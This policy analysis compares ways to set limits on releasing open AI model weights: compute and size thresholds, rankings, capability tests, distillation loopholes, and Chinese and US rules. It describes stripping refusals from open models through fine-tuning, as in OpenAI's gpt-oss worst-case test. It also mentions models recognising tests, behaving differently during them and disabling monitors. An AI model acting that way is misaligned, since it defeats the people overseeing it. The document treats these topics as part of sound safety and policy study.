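The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model reads the token and predicts the next one. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, such as those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other.

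For many recent models, N must be the number of active parameters, because their "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) ("Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem") credits DeepSeek with improving this design in early 2025, which greatly cut the computation needed to run a model.

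Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone who put the full trillion parameters into the formula would get about 9 × 10²⁵, roughly thirty times too much.

Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. For its 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure.

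Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of that speed, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It could train Kimi K2 in less than nine days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can therefore check the company's figure without seeing the model.

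### The three tests in China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. Under the item for the largest models, an export would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

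- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability has reached a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) also gives the parameter count and mentions "certain world-leading capabilities", but does not include the compute figure.

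According to Token Runner, the draft would also restrict AI agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. It would also restrict the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

These tests would not work as a release threshold in their present form, because companies may export restricted technologies with a licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies") reports that models already released openly fall outside the controls and that future open releases can get automatic licences. The draft shows where Beijing would set a threshold, but publishing the weights of a model above it would have little consequence.

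The ministries took comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November, and Token Runner found no final version on 28 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft appeared, and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised it as the largest open model in the world.

### The same number in American rules

American rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations since 2023, though not to forbid publication. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

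A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued its AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule exempted open weights because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the controls would have loosened each time someone published a stronger open model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

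Two state laws still use the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above that threshold to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it. The largest companies must also publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws allow developers to publish model weights.

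The two governments have independently written down the same amount of compute, 10²⁶ operations, which would make it an obvious opening offer in a negotiation. But the US exempted open weights from its export rule, and China proposes to allow them. Agreeing on the number would not settle the harder question of whether to stop anyone from publishing weights.

The MIRI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would set a training limit a hundred times lower, banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring monitoring above 10²² FLOP.

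### Which open models each line would catch

The table applies these lines to six open models. For the two newest Kimi models, the entries under compute are inferences from their size.

| Open model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ line | 10²⁶ line | 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Over | Under | Under |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | Over | Under | Under |
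| SEA-LION v4, Qwen version (2025) | 32 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ | Over | Under | Under |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ | Over | Under | Under |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | – | Almost certainly over | Probably under | Over |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | At least 2.8 trillion | – | Almost certainly over | Probably under | Over |

The figure for Kimi K3 comes from *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* ("Chinese open models reach a new height in parameter count"; *Science and Technology Daily*, 2026), which called K3 the largest open model at the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro later became the largest, so it should have at least as many parameters.

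Kimi K3 could stay below 10²⁴ FLOP only with implausibly little training. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did Kimi K2, the model would have to use fewer than 11 billion active parameters, or 0.4% of its total. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would also be hard. Even with 40 trillion tokens, the model would need more than 400 billion active parameters, thirteen times as many as Kimi K2 has.

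The size test would also cover Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website, reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and that Alibaba planned to publish its weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have exceeded a limit based on ranking when it launched in October, because it scored second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely used index. The older models in the table dropped out of any top ten long ago.

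The 10²⁶ threshold, the one number on which the two governments agree, therefore probably covers none of these six models. The 10²⁴ threshold covers all of them, including SEA-LION v4, a model for South-East Asian languages released in Singapore that few people would call dangerous. Epoch AI ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber capabilities, but if it is about as large as GLM-5 and Z.ai used a similar amount of training, it falls below both fixed thresholds in China's draft, and only its ranking could bring it under control.

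### Better methods and the ageing of a fixed line

Compute became a popular measure because, for models built in the same way, more training compute generally gives more ability. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month pace continued, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP by using about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years and 4 × 10²⁴ in three. Even halving every 14 months would undermine a fixed compute limit within a few years.

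The models in the table show the same trend. Kimi K2 came out a year after Llama 3.1 405B and was much better at programming, although Moonshot used only about a thirteenth of the compute. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* reports a bigger saving for Baidu's ERNIE 5.1, which is said to perform like a flagship model with 6% of the pre-training compute of comparable models. If pre-training a comparable model took 10²⁶ FLOP, pre-training ERNIE 5.1 would have taken 6 × 10²⁴. The 6% covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, so the full saving may be smaller.

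BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, reports that American chip controls and tighter financing pushed Chinese developers to concentrate on computational efficiency. A limit based on training compute would therefore tend to restrict American models before equally capable Chinese ones, which makes it a poor basis for a deal meant to bind both sides equally.

Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve. MOFCOM already promises to revise its catalogue, but the revision it describes would loosen controls by removing technologies that are no longer advanced, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries plan to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies"), which reprints the ministry's answers to journalists. That makes sense for an export control meant partly to protect a national lead. It would be a mistake for a safety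 limit, because a model that can help someone make a virus remains dangerous after better models have appeared.

The MIRI draft deals with the problem by also restricting research, so that people don't find more efficient methods. If a limit applied only to releases, developers could keep improving their methods in private and publish ever stronger models that stayed below the limit.

### How distillation gets around a compute limit

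Distillation weakens a compute limit more directly, because the formula counts only the computation used to train the new model (the student). It leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model (the teacher), although the student benefits from it.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gives an idea of how much a smaller model can gain from training on a larger model's output. DeepSeek generated most of a set of about 800,000 examples with R1 and trained several smaller open models on the set. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition for American high-school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, without those examples, it solved 47%.

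If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each (an assumption for illustration), one pass through them would take

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train the starting model. No plausible threshold would register such an addition.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", offers a simple way around a release threshold. A company can train a model above the threshold, keep its weights private as the rule requires, then distil it into a student below the threshold and publish that. A rival can do the same by paying for access to the closed model and training a student on its answers. The student usually doesn't match its teacher in everything, but it may come close in the skill that made the teacher too dangerous to publish.

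A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's, or treat every student of a model above the threshold as above it too. New York legislators tried something similar in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. DeepSeek's student models would have cost far less than that.

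Any such rule also needs evidence of where the training data came from, which removes much of the simplicity of a compute limit. The weights don't include a record of which other models' output was used in training. Ordinary web pages now contain a great deal of text written by AI models, so nearly every new model has learned something from older ones, and the rule would have to set a limit on how much is allowed.

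### Hidden data and computation after release

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can read the number of parameters from the files. The number of training tokens is harder to check, because a model is the same size whether its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens or 60 trillion. Mozilla's check of open releases also suggests that developers disclose little about their training data.

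For a model near the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount of training data can determine whether it is over. A model with 300 billion active parameters takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 40 trillion tokens and 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 60 trillion. A government that suspected a rival's developer of understating its data would have to ask for the training records or for evidence of how long the chips had run.

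The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as training. After pre-training, developers often have a model attempt millions of problems and reward the attempts that succeed, which can take a lot of computation. California's law counts fine-tuning and later modifications along with the original training run. A rule that counted only pre-training would give developers a reason to move computation into the later stages.

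No version of the rule covers the computation used to run a model. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model solved more competition mathematics problems the longer it was allowed to reason before answering. Someone who has downloaded a model can let it reason for longer, or run hundreds of copies and keep the best result. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a user who had Kimi K2 write a billion tokens would spend about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one part in 40,000 of the compute used to train it. This extra computation may make the model much more capable than when it answers immediately, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

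### Weaknesses of size and ranking

Size is the easiest of the three measures to check and probably the easiest to evade. A site such as Hugging Face could automatically reject any upload above 2 trillion parameters. But a developer can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose very little capability, or train a larger one and remove some less useful experts before publishing it.

Size is also a poor measure of how much compute went into training a model. For example, the version of SEA-LION v4 that People's Daily describes builds on a Qwen model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, all of them active, so its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the training compute of Kimi K2, though the Qwen model is about a thirtieth of the size.

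A ranking avoids the ageing problem because the top ten rises with the state of the art, and it also covers efficient and distilled models. However, a model's position depends on other models. Suppose a developer finishes a model that ranks eighth in the world and can break into hospital networks. The developer waits four months, during which five better models come out and its own drops to thirteenth. It is then allowed to release the weights, even though the hospitals may be no better protected than before.

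A model's rank on general tests can also be a poor guide to a particular danger, since a model could rank twentieth overall but second at hacking. Developers could argue about which evaluations are "mainstream", or about whether three versions of one company's model count as three places or one. They could also keep a model off the public leaderboards until after its release.

### The case for such lines

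Despite these faults, a compute threshold can be applied before a model exists. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can calculate whether the model will exceed the threshold, and a government can ask for notice months ahead. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until it has been trained, and by then the developer has spent the money and wants to release it.

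Training compute also costs almost nothing to estimate, and two governments that distrust each other could check each other's calculations without sharing anything sensitive. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would be easier to agree on than a test for biological weapons, which would require American and Chinese officials to discuss which questions are dangerous and perhaps reveal what they know about the answers. MOFCOM defends its draft in similar terms, arguing in answers reprinted by Wallstreetcn that specific technical indicators for most of the listed technologies keep the controls narrow and show companies what is covered.

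These advantages matter most if crossing the threshold leads to a test rather than an immediate ban. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold if they seem capable enough.

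A compute threshold that only triggers testing can be crude and low, because a harmless model that crosses it only has to be tested. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would have missed GLM-5. One of 10²⁴ would have sent GLM-5, Kimi K2 and SEA-LION v4 for testing. Testers could presumably have cleared SEA-LION v4, a South-East Asian language model, fairly quickly, whereas a ban at 10²⁴ would have kept it from being published.

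Another feature of China's draft worth copying in a trigger is that a model needs to meet only one of the three conditions. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, though probably not the compute threshold. A small distilled model that outperformed most of its rivals would fall below both thresholds but meet the ranking condition. The three conditions together would still miss a modest model with one dangerous speciality, because nobody can identify such a model from its size, training compute or general ranking.

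## Limits set by tested dangerous capabilities

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), less than a sixth of the 2 trillion at which China's draft would restrict a model's export. Yet Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. A capability threshold could cover such a model, and compute or size would then determine only which models need testing.

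To write a dangerous-capability threshold, someone has to name a harm, describe an attacker, choose test tasks that represent the harm, set the score at which a model crosses the threshold, and add a safety margin.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies most of these steps to cyberattacks. It starts with outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Each must have a plausible path, cause devastating damage that is immediate or beyond repair, and be impossible to achieve today without general-purpose AI. One listed outcome is a break-in at a normally defended organisation that causes mass casualties or heavy financial losses and costs attackers far less than it otherwise would.

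Meta considers attackers with high and low skill, both inside and outside governments. This range matters because a model that adds nothing to an intelligence agency's abilities may still make a novice a competent hacker.

In the simple tasks, the model must break into a single vulnerable machine or solve a "capture the flag" puzzle by exploiting a flaw to find hidden text. In the realistic tasks, it must work its way through a defended network of several machines, or find and exploit a serious flaw in a large body of real software.

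Meta gives the model ten attempts at each simple challenge. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" and ends the testing. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and does not deploy the model until the realistic tests are complete. Finishing one attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off an alarm would confirm the rating.

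The number of attempts affects the result a great deal. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With ten attempts, a model needs a success rate of only about 13% per attempt to have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Two governments that agreed on a 75% pass mark but allowed different numbers of attempts would therefore have very different thresholds.

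A release threshold also needs a safety margin, since nobody can withdraw the weights later. Roughly, a model should pass only if

W + T + E < D,

where W is the highest score testers can get from the model after modifying it, T is what better tools might add after release, E allows for error in the test, and D is the score at which the harm becomes realistic. Suppose D is 60 points. A model that testers can push to 50 would fail if they expected better tools to add 10 points and allowed 5 for error. W can be measured, but T is a forecast and D depends on expert judgement.

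### Biological weapons and loss of control

American companies largely agree on which biological harm and which attacker concern them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the shared concern as AI that gives non-experts significantly more help in creating biological threats than the other resources they could use. Meta adds separate outcomes for skilled groups, including the development of new biological weapons.

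Because testers cannot ask a novice to make a real pathogen, they give the model harmless substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and compare its results with those of trained biologists. A model that matches the experts may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so a high score is a reason for concern but does not prove that the model is dangerous.

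Loss of control can occur without a human attacker. Meta looks for failures in people's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. The relevant model abilities include recognising a test, behaving differently during it, and disabling a monitor. Meta describes this kind of threat modelling as immature.

It is also unclear whether a limit on releasing weights would reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Meta thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai left it out of their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They say they will add the risk if the evidence changes. However, the framework notes that a developer cannot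 force a fix onto downloaded copies. That would matter if a model turned out to be hard to control.

A biological limit would be the easiest for the two countries to define in the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that an earlier framework from Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has a red line against "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The American industry uses similar wording, and neither government gains anything when amateurs can make viruses. The two governments would still have to agree on the questions used to test models.

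The US and China would find it easier to agree on how to test models for cyberattack capabilities than on whether to limit the release of models that have them. Z.ai already compares its models with American ones on public benchmarks, and hacking tests are easy to judge because a break-in either succeeds or fails. But both governments have reasons to want models that are good at hacking, for their own defenders and spies.

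### Why refusals are the wrong test for an open model

People who download an open model can remove its refusals, so a test of refusals measures only the version the developer uploads. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticised earlier open releases for relying on such tests.

Testing a model only in its released form can understate the danger of releasing its weights. In OpenAI's own tests, its open model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training removed the refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

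Most criminals could not do this training themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The test therefore has to assume the most capable attacker who is likely to try, even if the main worry is about novices.

If Meta might release a model's weights, it promises to train the model further in dangerous fields to estimate how capable it could become in them. Meta's framework also gives an example of a refusal standard for biology, in which at least 80% of responses to ordinary dangerous requests are safe, and at least 40% are safe under typical attacks. Such a score should not influence a decision on open release if an attacker can cheaply reduce refusals to zero.

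### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

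The biology training helped considerably, but the modified model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of four internal tests, and by one point. It still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

After the hacking training, the model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

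OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cyber, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also checked how much the model would add to what other open models could already do in biology, then published the weights.

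This is much better evidence than a refusal test, but a real attacker might do better than OpenAI's researchers did. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not restore the dangerous documents filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing, so it had little reason to spend another million dollars looking for a result that would stop the launch.

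A shared threshold would have to specify the attacker's budget, tools and time as well as the score. Otherwise a developer could pass by attacking its own model half-heartedly.

Tse and colleagues now call this kind of test a necessary step before open release, and cite OpenAI's study as an example. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and gave vetted security partners early access to the model. The scores are useful because they measure ability rather than refusals, but they cover only the finished model and do not show what further training could add.

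### The lines that already exist

Many American companies have written rules of this kind. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, uses "Critical Capability Levels". Chinese institutions have similar rules, partly because they drew on American ones. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 roadmap, introduced a "yellow line", an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous "red line". It presents the yellow line as an extension of safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

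In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese AI developer among them. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the two texts are similar and sometimes identical, but that the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what companies will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese text has a specific line on open source.

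The English version of the Chinese commitments has a weak line on open source, which asks companies to "adopt appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives" without saying which measures are appropriate. It also asks them to set "realistic" risk baselines and to attack their own models in tests before release.

| Rules | The line | Provision for open weights |
|---|---|---|
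| OpenAI, as applied to gpt-oss | "High" capability, such as meaningful help for novices in making known biological threats | Tests on maliciously modified versions |
| Meta | "High" risk: the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Further training in dangerous fields to find the upper limit |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Yellow lines as warnings, red lines for unacceptable risks | Crossing a red line can restrict public release |
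| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | The Shanghai lines, reached at a lower level of ability if the model is open | Full release, restricted or staged release, or suspension |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Red lines that companies identify | No specific line on open source, by Singer's comparison |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Risk baselines that companies define | "Appropriate" safety measures |

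Tse and colleagues address release most directly, sorting models into three zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model if the risk remains acceptable even after malicious modification. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. It is encouraging that Z.ai, a leading Chinese open-weight developer, helped write this and so endorsed the principle that some models should stay unpublished.

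The open-weight framework recommends a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's abilities, the likely attackers, the conditions of use and society's defences. It does not attach a test score to each zone. A company can use that as a guide, but two rival governments could apply it to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

The Shanghai lines have not stopped releases so far. In tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyberattacks. In August 2026, however, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

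All these rules are voluntary, which leads to inconsistency. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to compare the two models' weapons risks.

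The Chinese government has not publicly set a threshold either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. Beijing may later introduce "tiered governance" of open models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

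### Choices between open and closed

A model that fails a test for open release need not stay entirely private. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which access depends on how safe the developer can show the model to be:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- Credentialed researchers could download a model that exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already vet their users in this way.
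- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.

They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, but would leave setting the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and outside experts. A developer might have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that uses test results to support precise claims about the model's safety.

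The tiers would reduce the drawbacks of a mutual threshold, because crossing it would not cut off all outside research. But a researcher who downloads the weights has a full copy, and a single leak would have the same effect as publication. The two governments would have to decide how many approved users a model could have before they treated it as released. Sandboxes avoid the problem but rule out some research that needs the weights.

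Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, with only a short delay before full release. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models and have not set a date for opening them to everyone. A delay gives defenders time to repair software, but it helps much less against a biological threat, because preparing a defence may take years.

### Where capability tests can go wrong

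A model may be more dangerous than its scores suggest. Testers can miss a useful tool or give up too early, and Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The choice of benchmark also affects which models a limit would cover. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A threshold of 80% on CyberGym would therefore block the release of both models' weights, while a threshold of 70% on ExploitBench would allow Z.ai to release GLM-5.3.

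Developers can also train on public benchmarks. The Shanghai framework uses the question sets WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench to check whether a model crosses its biological red line. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on WMDP's biology questions and part of LAB-Bench. A shared threshold would need at least some questions that developers had never seen.

Attackers and defenders can use the same skill. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. A strict cyber threshold would keep such models from volunteers who maintain free software and cannot pay for a closed service. Meta addresses this by studying how much a dangerous skill would help each side and considering giving defenders access first.

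Tse and colleagues go further and let the threshold depend on society's resilience, so the same model could be too dangerous today but acceptable once people have fixed enough software. This makes sense for cyberattacks, but it complicates a deal between two countries because published weights also reach countries with poor defences. A threshold suited to American and Chinese banks could leave hospitals elsewhere exposed.

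The hardest case is a model that passes the test but becomes dangerous after further training. Z.ai writes on its model page for GLM-5.3 that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training done after pre-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on benchmarks for exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2 had been openly available since June, so another well-funded group could have tried similar training on it.

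Extra hacking training hardly helped gpt-oss, but that result does not rule out larger gains, because better tools could also raise a model's abilities without changing its weights. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which models hacked more effectively when software helped them keep track of a task and delegate parts of it.

A larger safety margin reduces this risk but blocks more harmless models. Repeated testing after release would warn defenders but could not undo the release. A fair agreement would therefore have to judge a developer by the test that applied on the day it released the model, and improve the test for the next model.

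### Making open models safer

Developers could publish more capable models under a threshold if they could remove dangerous knowledge so that attackers could not restore it. Attempts to do this after training have had poor results. Tse and colleagues report that researchers defeated leading "unlearning" methods by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

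According to the studies Tse and colleagues cite, filtering dangerous material out of the data before training makes models much more resistant to malicious fine-tuning than repairing them afterwards does, and the filtered models perform just as well on unrelated tasks.

Reducing the biology in its training data seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. But halving the amount of biology is a much weaker measure than removing the hazardous parts, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. The result shows that testers still have to check what a model knows, even when its developer says it filtered the data.

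Even when filtering works, an attacker can give the model the missing documents to read. A worst-case test of a filtered model should therefore include a web browser and a collection of relevant papers. Filtering is also limited because researchers do not yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities.

Another approach is to confine a dangerous ability to a separate module during training, so that a developer could leave that module out of the published weights. Researchers at Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tried this with selected abilities. Amodei called the work promising in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, but Tse and colleagues note that it has succeeded only at small scale.

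If the method worked for large models, a developer could publish a version without the module, provided it passed the worst-case test, and offer the complete model to approved laboratories. This would suit biology best, because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Hacking is harder to isolate. The modified gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general skills such as planning and using tools, which developers are trying to improve in every new model.

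## Limits tied to what the rival has already released

Suppose an American model fails a capability test, but anyone can already download a Chinese model that is just as good at hacking. Blocking the American release would then do little to protect hospitals and banks, and American developers would lose users to the Chinese model. This is the case for limits that depend on what the rival country has already published. The strictest version is a parity ceiling, under which a country lets its developers publish only models that are no more capable than the rival's best open model.

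### The plan reported in July 2026

On 13 July 2026, the Washington Post reported that the US government and the AI industry were exploring a release framework for open models that could use the leading Chinese open models as a reference. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026), a commentary that traces how the story spread, says the report relied on one anonymous source. A secondary summary added that an American model no stronger than the reference might go through a simpler release process. Some retellings then described this as a rule that American models must not surpass Chinese ones.

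A simpler process for weaker models would be much less restrictive than a ceiling, because the developer of a stronger model would face the ordinary review and might still publish afterward. The commentary found no draft policy, agency document or White House confirmation, and no indication of whether officials would compare models on cybersecurity, programming or overall ability. So there is no good evidence that the US government proposed a parity ceiling.

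Some American companies wanted new rules for open models. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds such models, and similar firms had recently pitched the administration a framework, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether their pitch involved a comparison with Chinese models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in August the White House left open models out of its voluntary review, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict them after release. A fast track for open models would therefore have no review to shorten. But officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

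A ceiling would currently leave American developers some room to release stronger open models. By Raschka's December scores, an American developer could publish a model up to 14 points better than Amazon's Ergo, but Anthropic could not publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.2.

### Marginal risk

The argument for any such rule is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible:

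marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose that 2 criminal groups a year could carry out a certain attack using only search engines and older software, and that the best Chinese open model raises the number to 10. An American developer then publishes a slightly better model, which raises it to 11. Measured against the world just before the American release, the marginal risk is 1 more group a year, although the two releases together have added 9.

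In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, assessed the marginal risk of open weights by comparing their dangers with those of closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. The Associated Press article *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024) stressed that the decision held only "for now".

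Tying limits to what the rival has already released keeps governments from banning a release that would change almost nothing. This is harder to apply when two models merely score the same, because the second can still add scale, reliability or ease of access, according to the commentary on the July report. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is so large that it needs a lot of expensive hardware. An American model with the same hacking skill and a hundredth of the size would make that skill available to many more people.

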